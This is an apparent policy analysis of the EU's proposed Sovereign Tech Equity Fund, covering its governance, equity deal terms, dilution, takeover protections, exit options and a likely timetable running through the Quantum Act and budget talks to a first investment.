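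Pressure to spread the money across countries will remain, because all 27 would help pay for the EU's contribution. Governments could ask the fund to invest in a minimum number of countries, or object to a third French investment in a row. One answer is to spread the benefits in other ways, such as supporting suppliers in smaller countries or paying the fund's profits into the EU budget. The Commission could also leave smaller investments to the funds of funds, which can reach countries where no company could use €300 million.

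An independent investment committee would make it harder for governments to trade favours. Ministers would set the goals and the list of technologies, while experts on fixed terms would approve each deal. This only works if governments don't appoint the experts as national representatives. Canada's national pension investor is a possible model. It invests independently of ministers, who appoint its directors with advice from a nominating committee. But it only has to earn a good return, which is a simpler task than STEF's would be. A committee told to pursue both profit and European sovereignty could justify almost any decision.

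Published criteria would help with that problem if they specified how much return the fund may give up for a strategic purpose. A committee could then reject a weak proposal without arguing about what sovereignty means. STEF could handle exceptions as Britain does, where a senior civil servant who considers a project poor value can ask the minister for a written instruction, which the government normally publishes. Ministers could still save a favoured company, but they would have to take public responsibility for the decision and find the money outside the fund's normal budget.

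Conflict-of-interest rules would have to cover public officials as well as private managers. A committee member who owns shares in a company, has recently worked for it or advises one of its rivals should take no part in decisions about it. The same should apply to a public bank that already owns a stake, since new money from STEF could raise the value of the bank's shares or save it from a loss. Such conflicts will be common, because Europe has few technology companies of the size STEF would fund and public investors already own part of many of them.

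## Buying, holding and selling a stake

The European Commission's announcement gives none of the terms on which STEF would buy shares. Kitson reports that the stakes would be "substantial", and officials expect the fund to hold them for a long time, but everything else about the stakes is open.

A hypothetical deal illustrates the choices. A European chip company worth €4 billion wants to raise €1 billion by issuing new shares. STEF supplies €600 million and other investors €400 million.

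### Checking the company

A funding round of this size usually takes a few months. One investor offers a price and the main conditions in a short document called a term sheet. Lawyers, accountants and engineers then check the company before anyone signs a binding contract. They read its accounts and customer contracts and find out what rights earlier investors hold. They also make sure the company owns its patents, because a university sometimes owns part of the technology behind a company its researchers founded.

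Commercial investors also want to know why a company needs so much money. Vestbee, a platform for startups and investors, warns founders who approach the Scaleup Europe Fund that they must show a large market, strong growth and technology that rivals can't easily copy, not just that they are European and in a strategic industry. Payment can come well after an investment is announced. When EQT (2026) announced the fund's investment in the Finnish satellite company ICEYE, the deal still needed regulatory approvals.

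Riskier investments are harder to check. A quantum company may have almost no sales, and the few people who can judge its machine often work for it or for a rival. STEF could respond by paying in stages, for example €200 million at signing and €400 million once a prototype works. If the prototype fails, the fund loses €200 million instead of €600 million. But the company can't order the equipment for a factory with only the first payment, and its engineers may focus on passing the test in the contract when a different problem matters more.

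### Agreeing a price

In the example, the company is worth €4 billion before the round and €5 billion afterwards, its post-money valuation, because the round adds €1 billion in cash. STEF's €600 million therefore buys 12% of the company, rather than the 15% it would be if calculated from the €4 billion valuation.

Investors value an established company from its profits or from the prices of similar companies. For a young company they have to guess, and the guess can change quickly. ICEYE was valued at €2.4 billion in December 2025, according to *ICEYE reaches €2.4 billion valuation following Series E round* by NSSIF, a British government fund that owns a stake in it. Six months later it raised money at a valuation of more than €10 billion. It had over €250 million in revenue in 2025 and signed orders worth over €1.5 billion, according to Europe Sun's *ICEYE Leads a New Era of Sovereign Intelligence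 from Space*. The new valuation was therefore about 40 times its 2025 revenue.

The Scaleup Europe Fund's €300 million bought about 3% of ICEYE at that price, but would have bought about 12.5% at the December valuation. Private investors accepted the same valuation as the fund and ICEYE had the orders to support it, so the difference doesn't mean the fund overpaid. But it shows how much more an investor can pay by waiting until a company has proved itself, which is a good argument for STEF to invest earlier and take more risk. However, an earlier investor also buys into companies that never take off, which price comparisons like this one leave out.

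When the fund buys existing shares, its money goes to the shareholders selling them rather than to the company. Only €450 million of ICEYE's €1 billion round was for new shares, and the rest went to selling shareholders. Staunstrup (2026), in *EQT:s nya jättefond gör debut, satsar på finskt spionsatellitbolag*, reports that the fund bought both new and existing shares. Some of its €300 million therefore paid out earlier investors, although Fadilpasic (2026), in *Europe's $6B Tech Fund Just Made Its First Big Investment*, describes the sum as a contribution to the company's development. EQT's announcement doesn't say how much the fund spent on each type of share.

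STEF has reason to buy existing shares, because early investors whose funds are ending need cash and may push for a sale of the whole company if no European will buy their shares. Taxpayers might still object if a fund for European technology spends half its money paying out venture capitalists.

### Ordinary shares, preference shares or a loan

Ordinary shares give their holders a proportional part of what is left after everyone else has been paid. When someone buys the company, investors with preference shares can normally choose between getting their money back first and taking their proportional part of the price. The table compares the two for STEF's €600 million. It assumes that everyone in the €1 billion round buys the same kind of share, that nobody else holds preference shares and that the company has no debts.

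| STEF holds | Company sells for €500 million | Company sells for €2 billion | Company sells for €15 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares | €60 million | €240 million | €1.8 billion |
| Preference shares | €300 million | €600 million | €1.8 billion |

Preference shares help an investor most when a company disappoints without collapsing. They make no difference if the company is a great success or if there is nothing left to sell. Founders and staff, who usually hold ordinary shares, get less from a poor sale as a result, so they have less reason to stay when things go badly.

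They also make valuations less reliable. The headline figure is calculated as if every share were equally valuable, although some carry much better rights. Gornall and Strebulaev's *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020) found that 135 American startups with reported values above $1 billion were overvalued by 48% on average. If private investors in a round receive preference shares, STEF should seek them as well, because paying the same price for ordinary shares would be worse than market terms.

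A convertible loan lets both sides postpone agreeing on a share price. The lender receives shares in the next funding round, often at a 20% discount. At that discount, STEF's €600 million would convert into €750 million of shares, whatever the share price. If the price had tripled by then, €600 million of ordinary shares bought today would be worth €1.8 billion, so the fund would have given up most of the gain by lending instead. If the price had halved, those shares would be worth only €300 million. Lenders often negotiate a maximum conversion price to keep more of the gain, but then both sides have to negotiate what the company is worth.

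Convertible loans suit governments that need to invest quickly, because the share price can be set later. Britain's Future Fund lent about £1.1 billion to nearly 1,200 companies during the pandemic, matching money from private investors. It applied fixed eligibility rules instead of picking companies individually, and the government ended up with a stake in a football club, Bolton Wanderers. A fund making a few deals of €600 million has time to negotiate a price, so it has less need for such loans.

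### Leading the round or joining it

The lead investor in a funding round negotiates the price, does most of the checks on the company and usually gets a seat on the board. Other investors can accept its terms or stay out. Joining a round that another investor leads is cheaper for a public fund and gives it good evidence that it has paid a market price, but leading gives it more influence over the terms, including any promise by the company to stay in Europe.

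In June, ICEYE named General Atlantic, an American investment firm, as the leader of the round. EQT announced its fund's investment on 5 August, somewhat earlier than the autumn start Stanciuc gave, and described the fund as a co-leader. Both descriptions can be true, but they make it hard to tell how much say the fund had over the price.

The fund also co-led Mistral's €3 billion round in September 2026. This was the fund's third investment, according to Lepke, Braun and colleagues in *Mistral AI*, a post by the fund's manager. The other leaders were Samsung of South Korea and PSG Equity, an existing investor. Both rounds therefore depended on money from inside and outside the EU.

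STEF could hardly be a junior partner in the example, where it supplies 60% of the money. The larger its share of a round, the less the other investors' agreement to the price shows that the price is fair, since they might not have invested without STEF. If STEF wants to finance companies that private investors consider too risky, it will often have to lead the round, which takes more specialist staff than joining one.

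### Board seats and vetoes

A 12% shareholder can't run a company but can negotiate for more influence than its votes would give it. A board seat gives it early information and a say in choosing the chief executive. But directors must act in the company's interest, even when the shareholder that nominated them wants something else. Some investors prefer an observer, who attends board meetings but doesn't vote.

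ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in September 2025 for about 11% of the company, which was valued at €11.7 billion. It also got a seat on Mistral's strategic committee, which advises on strategy and technology, and the two companies agreed to work together on using AI in ASML's machines. This business relationship may help explain why ASML was willing to supply most of the funding round. STEF would have no products to improve, so it would depend more on the shares it buys gaining value.

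The US government asked for much less influence over Intel. In August 2025 it agreed to buy 9.9% of the chipmaker for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already awarded but not paid out. It paid $20.47 a share, about 17% below the market price. It took no board seat and promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters. By the end of 2025 the shares traded at about $37, giving the government a large paper gain. Intel warned investors that having the government as a shareholder could hurt its sales abroad, where it earned about three-quarters of its revenue.

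STEF could ask for vetoes over decisions such as selling the company, moving its head office or transferring its main patents. EU merger law treats these vetoes as ordinary protection for a minority shareholder. But a veto over the budget or the choice of managers could count as joint control and bring the deal before the competition authorities.

### Investing again

Suppose the chip company does well and three years later raises more money by issuing new shares that make up 20% of the enlarged company. Each existing shareholder then owns a smaller part of the company, which investors call dilution. STEF's stake falls by a fifth, from 12% to 9.6%.

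If the new round raises €2.5 billion, the company is worth €12.5 billion afterwards. STEF can keep its 12% by buying 12% of the new shares, which costs €300 million.

| | Total invested | Stake | Value of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEF doesn't invest again | €600 million | 9.6% | €1.2 billion |
| STEF invests another €300 million | €900 million | 12% | €1.5 billion |

Dilution hasn't cost STEF any money in this case. Its smaller stake is worth twice what it paid, and the extra €300 million buys exactly €300 million of shares. Without the follow-on investment, STEF loses votes and a share of any later growth.

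The arithmetic is the same when a company is in trouble, but the decision is harder. If the new shares again make up 20% but raise only €500 million, the company is worth €2.5 billion and STEF's 9.6% is worth €240 million. Keeping its stake at 12% would cost STEF just €60 million. Governments find it hard to refuse a small sum that might save a well-known company, and the company may need another small sum a year later. STEF could protect itself by investing again only when a new outside investor sets the price, but a company might then fail because private investors had lost interest in its whole industry.

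Mistral's funding round illustrates dilution. Landauro and Howcroft report in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round* that the company raised €3 billion at a valuation of around €21 billion. If all of that money bought new shares and ASML bought none, ASML's stake fell from about 11.1% to 9.5%. The smaller stake would be worth €2 billion, compared with the €1.3 billion ASML paid. ASML would have had to invest about €330 million in the round to keep its 11.1% stake.

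Mistral's valuation had "nearly doubled" in a year, according to The Next Web's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, but €3 billion of the new figure is the cash investors had just put in. On the same assumptions, the share price rose by a little over half.

The Scaleup Europe Fund's €300 million limit applies only to its first investment in a company. With follow-on investments over several rounds, it can put in €500 million or more, according to EQT's page on the fund. More than half of its companies are to be early investments, with extra money for those that do well. The gap that officials want STEF to fill is therefore narrower than their comparison of ticket sizes suggests. It consists mainly of companies that need more than €300 million from one investor at once.

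### How many companies the fund could back

A fund can't spend all its capital on first investments. Suppose STEF reaches €50 billion and spends 15% of it on managers, lawyers and other costs over its life, equivalent to 1% a year for fifteen years. That leaves €42.5 billion. If it holds back 40% of this for follow-on investments, €25.5 billion remains, enough for about 42 companies at €600 million each.

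The table repeats the calculation for smaller funds and other ticket sizes. All of the assumptions are illustrative.

| Size of the fund | First tickets of €300 million | First tickets of €600 million | First tickets of €1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50 billion | 85 companies | 42 companies | 25 companies |
| €25 billion | 42 companies | 21 companies | 12 companies |
| €10 billion | 17 companies | 8 companies | 5 companies |

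The €17 billion reserve averages about €400 million for each of the 42 companies. That would cover one follow-on investment like the €300 million in the example, with about €100 million left over. Companies that fail early would need none of it, but the most successful ones could each need several times the average.

A small portfolio is a serious problem for an investor that relies on a few big successes. If one company in ten becomes a big success and their fortunes are unrelated, a fund with eight companies has a 43% chance of missing every success. With 42 companies, the chance is about 1%. But a crash in technology shares would hurt most of the companies together, so the real risk would be higher for both funds. If STEF is much smaller than planned, it should probably make smaller investments too, even though officials said they were creating it to make larger ones.

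### Are there enough companies?

If the fund spread forty-two first investments evenly over seven years, it would make six a year. AI companies based in the EU had far fewer well-known funding rounds above €300 million than that in 2025 and 2026.

| Company | Country | Date | Amount raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsing (AI for defence) | Germany | June 2025 | €600 million |
| Mistral | France | September 2025 | €1.7 billion |
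| AMI Labs (AI research) | France | March 2026 | About €890 million |
| Legora (AI for lawyers) | Sweden | March 2026 | About €475 million |
| Mistral | France | September 2026 | €3 billion |

The list has five rounds by four companies, and only Mistral's two reached the €1 billion in the example. It surely misses some deals. Including Britain would add several more, such as a $2 billion round by the data-centre company Nscale listed in *Global Startup Funding Watch* (2026), but British companies may not qualify for STEF. Even if the EU had three times as many rounds as the list shows, the fund would have to join about four out of every five.

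Quantum companies are further from this size. The largest EU quantum round of 2025 was probably in September, when the Finnish computer maker IQM raised $320 million (about €275 million), a quarter of everything EU quantum startups raised that year. An American venture firm, Ten Eleven Ventures, led the round, and Finnish public and pension investors took part. Specialist European investors have even less to invest. Quantonation in Paris recently launched a €220 million quantum fund, according to The Manila Times' *Europe urged to boost quantum investment amid funding gap* (2026). The entire fund is little more than a third of one STEF ticket.

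Investments this large would also buy very large stakes. In early 2026 IQM agreed to a deal that valued it at about $1.8 billion (roughly €1.55 billion) before new money. A €600 million investment at that price would give STEF 28% of the company. IQM would need a plan for spending twice what it had raised in its largest round, and its other shareholders would have to accept a public fund as one of its most powerful owners.

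Past funding rounds probably understate how much money companies could use. Founders ask for what they think investors will give them, and a company that could have built a €1 billion factory may have settled for a €200 million laboratory. STEF would also cover semiconductors, cybersecurity and biotechnology, and chip factories can be especially expensive. But companies can meet some large needs with debt instead of equity. Mistral also borrowed $830 million in 2026, and lenders will often finance data centres and equipment that they could sell if the borrower failed.

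The number of suitable companies could grow if STEF invested steadily for years, but not by much in the first two years, when political pressure to show results would be greatest.

### If money outruns good companies

American data suggest how far a large new buyer such as STEF could push up prices. Gompers and Lerner's *Money Chasing Deals?* (2000) studied more than 4,000 venture investments between 1987 and 1995 and found that doubling the money flowing into venture funds raised valuations by 7% to 21%. The companies did not go on to succeed more often, which suggests that the extra money had pushed up prices without funding better opportunities.

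If valuations rose by 21%, the company in the example would be valued at €4.84 billion before the round, and STEF's €600 million would buy 10.3% of it instead of 12%. That would not ruin STEF, but the effect on valuations could be larger than in the whole American market because STEF would concentrate its money on a few dozen companies.

Plentiful money can also do some good. In *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (2013), Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found that startups first funded in busy periods for venture investment were more likely to go bankrupt, but those that reached the stock market were worth more and had produced more patents. Investors seem to try more unusual ideas when money is easy to raise. This supports a fund willing to take risks, provided it uses its money to back more experiments and not to pay a higher price in Mistral's next funding round.

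The simplest protection is to let STEF invest slowly. Fund managers often have about five years to make first investments, and a manager paid on the money invested has a reason to hurry. STEF could pay its manager a fixed budget and let unspent money stay in the fund. Finance ministers would have to leave that money there, which they might find hard in a bad year.

### Why a 12% stake does not stop a takeover

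In the example, the other shareholders own 88% of the company, so a foreign buyer could take control by buying only their shares. Shareholder agreements in private companies also usually include a drag-along clause, which lets a majority force everyone else to sell on the same terms. Without a veto or an exemption, STEF could have to sell its own stake to the kind of buyer it was supposed to keep out.

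Once a company is on the stock market, just over half of the votes is normally enough to choose the board. EU takeover law lets a successful bidder force the remaining shareholders to sell once it owns 90% of the company, or up to 95% in some countries. STEF's 12% stake would prevent this, but after dilution to 9.6% it would be too small to do so in countries with a 90% threshold. Even with 12%, the fund would be a small shareholder in a company that someone else controlled.

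Mergers and changes to a company's articles of association usually need two-thirds or three-quarters of the votes, depending on the country. STEF would need more than a third or a quarter of the votes, respectively, to block them on its own. At the €5 billion valuation, a quarter of the company would cost €1.25 billion, about twice the investment in the example.

A buyer can also get a company's staff and technology without buying any of its shares. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the American AI startup Inflection and paid about $650 million, mostly to license its technology.

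Germany has tried using a minority stake to keep a company at home. In June 2020 its public development bank, KfW, paid €300 million for about 23% of CureVac, a vaccine developer that the US government had reportedly tried to attract. CureVac listed in New York two months later, and its first Covid vaccine gave disappointing results in 2021. As the company issued new shares, the German stake gradually fell to about 13%. In 2025 BioNTech, another German company, agreed to buy CureVac for about $1.25 billion in its own shares, which made the public stake worth roughly half of what KfW had paid. CureVac stayed in German hands, but its poor results may have deterred foreign buyers more than the government's stake did.

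### Ways to keep a company in Europe

A contract could give STEF a veto over any sale to a non-EU buyer. If a European company later offered €8 billion for the chip company and an American one offered €10 billion, using the veto would cost the shareholders €2 billion. STEF would lose €240 million of that and the others €1.76 billion.

The other shareholders will consider this before they let STEF in. If they see a one-in-four chance of such a situation, the veto costs them an expected €440 million, or 11% of the company's €4 billion value before the round (somewhat less in today's money, because the loss would come years later). They could ask STEF to pay a higher price in return. American venture funds, which often hope to sell to large American technology companies, might invest elsewhere.

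A special share, often called a golden share, gives the state similar powers through the company's articles of association. The state keeps those powers even if it sells its ordinary shares, so STEF could take its profit and still protect the company. The United States obtained a golden share in June 2025 as a condition of allowing Nippon Steel of Japan to buy US Steel. The American president can use it to stop the company from moving its head office or shifting production abroad.

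EU law is less permissive about special state rights in companies. Since 2002 the EU's Court of Justice has struck down such rights in Portugal, France, Britain and elsewhere because they discouraged investors from other member states. The Commission itself brought those cases. But the court let Belgium keep special shares in two energy companies, because the government could oppose only certain decisions, had to give reasons and could be challenged in court. A special share for STEF would need similar limits, and would be easier to defend for a maker of military encryption than for a company that sells software to lawyers.

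STEF could also restrict resale through a right of first refusal, which would let it match any offer for the company's shares. Bidders dislike such rights because they may spend months examining a company, only for somebody else to buy it at the price they worked out. The right is also of little use without cash, and matching a €10 billion offer would take a fifth of STEF's planned capital.

The American deal with Intel includes a cheaper device, a right for the government to buy another 5% of the shares at $20 each, but only if Intel's ownership of its chip-making business falls below 51%. STEF could ask for a similar right that applied only if a company came under foreign control. If it could buy another 5% at the original €5 billion valuation, and a foreign buyer offered €15 billion, the right would be worth nearly €500 million. The other shareholders could still sell, but part of their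 gain would go to the public. Private investors would probably find a known price easier to accept than a veto that depends on politics.

Governments can block or attach conditions to many foreign takeovers without owning any shares. In December 2025 EU lawmakers agreed that every member state must screen foreign investments in sensitive fields such as AI, quantum technology and semiconductors. Screening costs taxpayers little and applies even to companies that would never accept STEF as a shareholder. But it doesn't replace the money a foreign buyer offered, so a company whose takeover is blocked may still run out of cash. Screening and equity stakes work better together, with STEF or another European investor ready to invest when a government blocks a takeover.

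### American stakes in quantum companies

The US government has also started to buy stakes in quantum companies, in smaller amounts than those planned for STEF. In October 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that IonQ, Rigetti and D-Wave were discussing deals to give the Commerce Department shares in return for at least $10 million each, although a department official denied that negotiations were under way. In May 2026 the department announced non-binding agreements to provide nine companies with a total of about $2 billion in return for minority stakes. IBM was to receive half of the money, and most of the smaller companies were to receive about $100 million each.

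This approach spreads money across several competing ways to build a quantum computer, which makes sense while nobody knows which will work. It also avoids having to find companies that can absorb €600 million. A European fund could copy it with the Scaleup Europe Fund's existing ticket sizes and save STEF for the few quantum companies that are ready to build factories.

### Selling the stake

After the follow-on investment in the example, STEF has invested €900 million and holds 12% of a company worth €12.5 billion. Its stake is valued at €1.5 billion, but STEF doesn't have that money until somebody buys the shares.

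A stock-market listing allows STEF to sell its stake while the company stays independent, but not all at once. Existing shareholders usually have to wait about six months after a listing to sell. Companies also often offer only 15% to 20% of their shares to the public at first. STEF's 12% stake would be more than half the size of that offering, so selling it quickly would push the price down. Selling might take several years, during which the price could fall for other reasons.

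Where a company lists matters less for control than officials sometimes suggest, since it can list in New York and keep its laboratories in Europe. But American listings tend to bring American shareholders, and later often American managers and acquisitions. ICEYE is considering a European listing, according to Staunstrup. IQM planned to go public in the United States by merging with a listed shell company, which is usually faster than an ordinary listing. If STEF required the companies it funds to list in Europe, they would want to know that European investors would pay about as much as American ones.

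A sale to a European company would keep ownership in Europe and pay STEF in one transaction, but a buyer would be hard to find. Few European technology companies could pay €12.5 billion, and those that could might be direct competitors, in which case the competition authorities might object. A buyer that knew STEF could not sell to foreigners would also have little reason to offer a generous price.

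Selling a stake to a foreign buyer would often bring the best price, but it could defeat the fund's purpose. In 2025 IonQ agreed to pay about $1.1 billion for Britain's Oxford Ionics, almost all of it in IonQ shares. Design & Reuse, a website for the chip industry, cited the purchase as an example of Europe losing its startups to American companies. The Quantum Act's limits on public purchases would make such deals less attractive.

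A foreign buyer can still make promises about a company's future. When SoftBank of Japan bought the British chip designer Arm in 2016, it legally committed to doubling Arm's British workforce within five years and keeping its head office in Cambridge. It did both, but then listed Arm in New York in 2023. Such commitments protect jobs for a few years, which may be enough for an ordinary company, but they are a weak safeguard for technology that European armies expect to rely on for decades.

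STEF could also hold a stake indefinitely. France and Germany each own about 11% of the aircraft maker Airbus, and Spain owns about 4%. The company's articles of association prevent any other shareholder from owning more than 15%, so no one can take it over. Airbus has still become one of Europe's most valuable companies, but it already had large sales and only one serious rival when it adopted those rules. A startup that needs new investors every two years has much less freedom to turn buyers away.

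Holding a stake for longer also raises the total return a company has to deliver for the same annual gain. An investment that doubles in seven years earns about 10% a year, while one that takes fifteen years to double earns less than 5%. Money tied up in an old stake can't pay for a new one, so a fund that never sells will stop investing once its capital runs out, unless governments add more or its companies pay large dividends. STEF could sell most of each stake after a listing and keep a small holding with limited special rights, but only if it had negotiated those rights before handing over the first €600 million.

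## From proposal to first investment

STEF is unlikely to buy its first stake before spring 2028, and late 2028 or early 2029 is more likely. These estimates are based on how long comparable EU laws and funds have taken, because the European Commission's announcement contains no timetable. The fund still lacks permission in EU law, money from the next EU budget and a manager who can sign a deal. Work on all three can go on at the same time, but some of the contracts depend on others.

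### What is due in February 2027

The next key date is February 2027, when the Commission is due to give details of the fund. Its announcement of 25 November doesn't mention that date or describe the document that would contain the details. It is unclear whether any official has formally promised them, so February is best treated as a target.

The Commission has missed such targets before. The Quantum Act was originally due in the second quarter of 2026, according to the European Parliament's page on the Act. *EU Quantum Act could arrive this year to support industry scale-up* (Tar, 2026) reports that Thomas Skordas, a senior Commission official, said in September that internal delays could push it into 2027. The Act came out almost five months after the second quarter ended. A similar delay would move the STEF details to July.

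The document could be a communication, a type of policy paper the Commission often uses to announce plans, which binds neither governments nor investors. The Commission could also propose a separate law for the fund or amend its proposal for the Quantum Act, but neither would bind anyone until Parliament and the Council passed it. An investment plan that came with signed contributions would bind only the institutions that had signed.

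In a November 2014 communication, the Commission announced that the European Fund for Strategic Investments, the guarantee scheme that came before InvestEU, would mobilise €315 billion. Seven weeks later it proposed a law that gave the size of the guarantee and named the programmes that would pay for the reserve. With STEF, the Commission has published the law first and left the numbers for later. A February communication with no legal text would therefore give Parliament and the Council nothing new to vote on, even if it contained a detailed budget.

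### What the Quantum Act would allow

The Act would "empower the Commission to establish" the fund, according to Business Quarter's *Europe proposes Quantum Act and investment fund* (2026). It would also let the EU own part of the fund, as GeekRadar reports.

The EU owns about 30% of the European Investment Fund. When that fund issued new shares in 2014, Parliament and the Council passed a short law that allowed the EU to buy some of them and limited how many. Business Quarter reports that the Quantum Act would grant a similar permission but leave STEF's investment capacity to be set in later agreements with participating institutions and investors. These agreements would also have to settle how many votes the EU gets for its money.

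STEF might also be allowed to borrow. According to Romano, the Commission suggested in June that its planned "equity capacity" could take out loans to invest more, without adding to member states' public debt. Lenders would want to know who repays them if the fund's companies fail. If the EU budget is to repay them, Parliament and governments will want to decide on the borrowing themselves.

How the Act delegates these later decisions will determine who has a say in them. EU laws often let the Commission fill in details through implementing acts, which a committee of national officials usually votes on first. They can also provide for delegated acts, which Parliament or the Council can block, normally within two months. If the Act leaves the details to the fund's statutes, the investors will negotiate them and Parliament will have little influence. MEPs may therefore ask for more rules in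 the Act itself, which would make the fund more accountable but delay the law.

### A fund for many technologies in a law about one

HedgeCo's *European Commission Proposes a €50 Billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* contains the only passage on STEF that reporters have quoted from the Act. The passage mentions only quantum companies and projects, although the fund is meant to cover other technologies too. The final law has to be clear about whether the fund can invest in them. Otherwise, if a chip company received €600 million, a rival could ask the EU's courts whether a quantum law permitted the investment.

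A wider fund is probably possible under the EU treaties. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the Commission planned, while preparing the Act, to base it on Articles 173, 180 and 184 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 173 covers industrial policy in general, and lawmakers used it for the 2014 purchase of European Investment Fund shares. The other two concern research. Article 184 allows programmes that only some member states join and pay for, which would suit a shared quantum laboratory better than a fund that buys shares.

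The larger risk is delay, because a dispute over either of two purchasing rules in the Act would hold up the fund, including its investments in biotechnology. The first rule would limit public purchases from foreign-controlled quantum companies, which could divide governments that have such companies on their territory. The second would affect ordinary government computer systems. GeekRadar reports that many public administrations would have to consider quantum-resistant encryption in purchases that begin six months after the law takes effect.

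Parliament and governments could also change the fund to suit a quantum law, for example by reserving a fifth of its money for quantum companies. A fifth of a €50 billion fund would be €10 billion, about nine times what EU quantum startups raised in 2025, and the manager would have trouble spending that much well.

The Commission still had good reasons to combine the fund with the Quantum Act. It was already preparing the Act, and its most ambitious option for the industrial part included new EU tools that could combine EU and national money for strategic projects. The wider equity capacity was less advanced. In June the Commission was only about to consult member states, the EIB Group and others on how to set it up, according to Europalov's *EU-strategi om europeisk teknologisuverenitet*. Quantum technology also has broad political support. In December 2023, all 27 EU governments signed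 a declaration that aims to make Europe the "quantum valley of the world". Governments that want the fund, such as France, now have a reason to help pass the whole Act.

A separate law might have been faster if the Commission had known what it should contain. The 2014 law on European Investment Fund shares took about three months, but it covered a single purchase of shares in an existing institution. If the Quantum Act stalls, lawmakers could still move the STEF provisions into a short, separate law.

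The Competitiveness Fund offers another way around a stalled Act, because its draft regulation would allow equity investments in many of the same technologies. National ministers agreed on part of their position on 16 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Regulation establishing European Competitiveness Fund (ECF)* (2026). They left every amount open until governments conclude the long-term budget, according to the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The Commission might be able to start a smaller version of STEF under the regulation, but the regulation depends on the budget talks even more than the Quantum Act does.

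### How long the law could take

A committee of the European Parliament will now draft changes to the Quantum Act while national officials work out the Council's position. Negotiators from both sides then meet with the Commission to agree on a single text, which Parliament and the Council vote on. No deadline applies to the early stages, so the speed depends mostly on how much the two institutions disagree.

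The table shows how long five earlier laws took and when the Quantum Act would take effect at the same pace. The Critical Raw Materials Act and the Net-Zero Industry Act support European mining and clean-technology manufacturing.

| Law | Proposed | Took effect | Time taken | Quantum Act at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Fund for Strategic Investments | January 2015 | July 2015 | 6 months | May 2027 |
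| Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform | June 2023 | March 2024 | 8 months | August 2027 |
| Critical Raw Materials Act | March 2023 | May 2024 | 14 months | February 2028 |
| Net-Zero Industry Act | March 2023 | June 2024 | 15 months | March 2028 |
| Chips Act | February 2022 | September 2023 | 19 months | July 2028 |

The two fastest laws dealt mainly with money, while the three slower ones also created new rules for companies or public authorities, as the Quantum Act would. The Chips Act is the closest match because it combined research funding, support for factories and powers to deal with shortages. The first seven months of 2028 are therefore a reasonable guess for the Quantum Act. Parliament and the Council could finish by the end of 2027 if they made it a priority, but they are also working on the chips and cloud laws that the Commission proposed in June.

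### What can happen in parallel

Parliament and the Council can work on the Act while national leaders negotiate the long-term budget. Leaders agreed on the current budget in July 2020, but the laws for many of its programmes took effect only the following spring. If they agree on the next one in December 2026, officials will have a year to finish the paperwork. If leaders take until summer 2027, STEF's EU money could easily arrive a few months after January 2028.

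Governments and the EIB Group can discuss contributions before the Act passes, but they will want to know the terms before they sign. Judging by the Scaleup Europe Fund, they may also wait until a manager is selected. Didymus (2026), in *EIFO anchors EQT-managed European scaleup fund with €200m commitment*, reported the Danish state fund's contribution in late June 2026, about a month after EQT was selected. The Danish fund had probably settled on a rough amount earlier. Its €200 million is 4% of the Scaleup Europe Fund's target, and the same share of STEF would be €2 billion.

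The search for a manager can also begin before the Act takes effect, as long as the contract is conditional on the Act passing. The EIC Fund's board selected EQT about three months after the call for managers closed, and EQT announced the first deal about three months later. STEF would need longer if it had to create a new legal vehicle, or if it repeated the EIC Fund's mistake of selecting companies first.

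Private investors can express interest at any time, but they won't sign until they know the manager, the fees and the order in which investors bear losses. STEF doesn't need the full €50 billion to begin, because funds usually start investing after a first closing, when an initial group of investors has signed. If STEF limited each investment to 6% of its capital, a first closing of €10 billion would allow investments of up to €600 million each. Investors also pay in stages, as the manager finds deals. A government that had promised €1 billion of the €10 billion would pay €60 million towards a first investment of €600 million, plus its share of the costs.

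If the EU offers a guarantee instead of cash, the guarantee agreement with the EIB Group could add another delay. The European Fund for Strategic Investments had its agreement within weeks of its law taking effect in 2015. InvestEU's law took effect in March 2021, but the Commission and the EIB Group didn't sign their agreement until March 2022.

The timetable below combines these estimates.

| Step | Earliest realistic date | More likely | What it has to wait for |
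|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders agree on the long-term budget | December 2026 | During 2027 | Agreement among all 27 governments |
| The Commission gives details of STEF | February 2027 | February to July 2027 | No legal step, but the budget talks limit what it can promise |
| Governments and the EIB Group make firm pledges | Summer 2027 | First half of 2028 | The fund's terms, and approval by national parliaments and the bank's board |
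| The Quantum Act takes effect | End of 2027 | First seven months of 2028 | Votes in Parliament and the Council |
| The fund chooses a manager | End of 2027 | Mid-2028 | A decision on who runs the selection |
| EU cash becomes available | January 2028 | Spring 2028 | The long-term budget and the Competitiveness Fund's regulation |
| Private investors sign | Early 2028 | Autumn 2028 | The manager, the fees and the order of losses |
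| The fund announces its first deal | Spring 2028 | Late 2028 or early 2029 | The Act, a manager and a first closing |

The earliest dates are possible only if nearly everything goes well at once, which rarely happens with EU funds. As a rough check, the Scaleup Europe Fund needed sixteen months. For STEF, the same period would run from February 2027 to June 2028, and STEF is starting with less in place.

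### Could the fund start before 2028?

Gupta reports that the fund is meant to start "by 2028" but doesn't name a source for the date. To start in 2027, the fund would need money from the current EU budget, the EIB Group or national governments.

The current EU budget could pay for very little. The European Innovation Council's entire 2026 budget, including grants, was about €1.4 billion, enough for two investments of €600 million if it funded nothing else. InvestEU's guarantee, which CEPS had in mind for its quantum fund, might support one or two early deals, but it covers only investments that partners approve by the end of 2027.

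The EIB could act sooner with its own money. In April 2015, almost three months before the law creating the European Fund for Strategic Investments took effect, the bank approved the first projects for that fund, including health centres in Ireland. The EU guarantee later covered such projects. The bank could similarly buy a stake in 2027 and transfer it to STEF once STEF existed.

The transfer price would have to be clear in advance. Suppose the bank buys a stake for €600 million that is worth €900 million by the time STEF is ready. If STEF pays the original price, its investors gain €300 million without taking the early risk. If it pays the current value, the bank keeps the gain. If the stake's value fell to €300 million instead, private investors would refuse to pay the original €600 million. The bank would also be left with the shares if the Quantum Act failed, so its board might want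 a guarantee from a few governments first.

A group of governments could also start the fund with their own money, and the EU could join later. This would be the quickest way to make a large investment, but those governments would write the first rules, and those who joined later might have to accept them.

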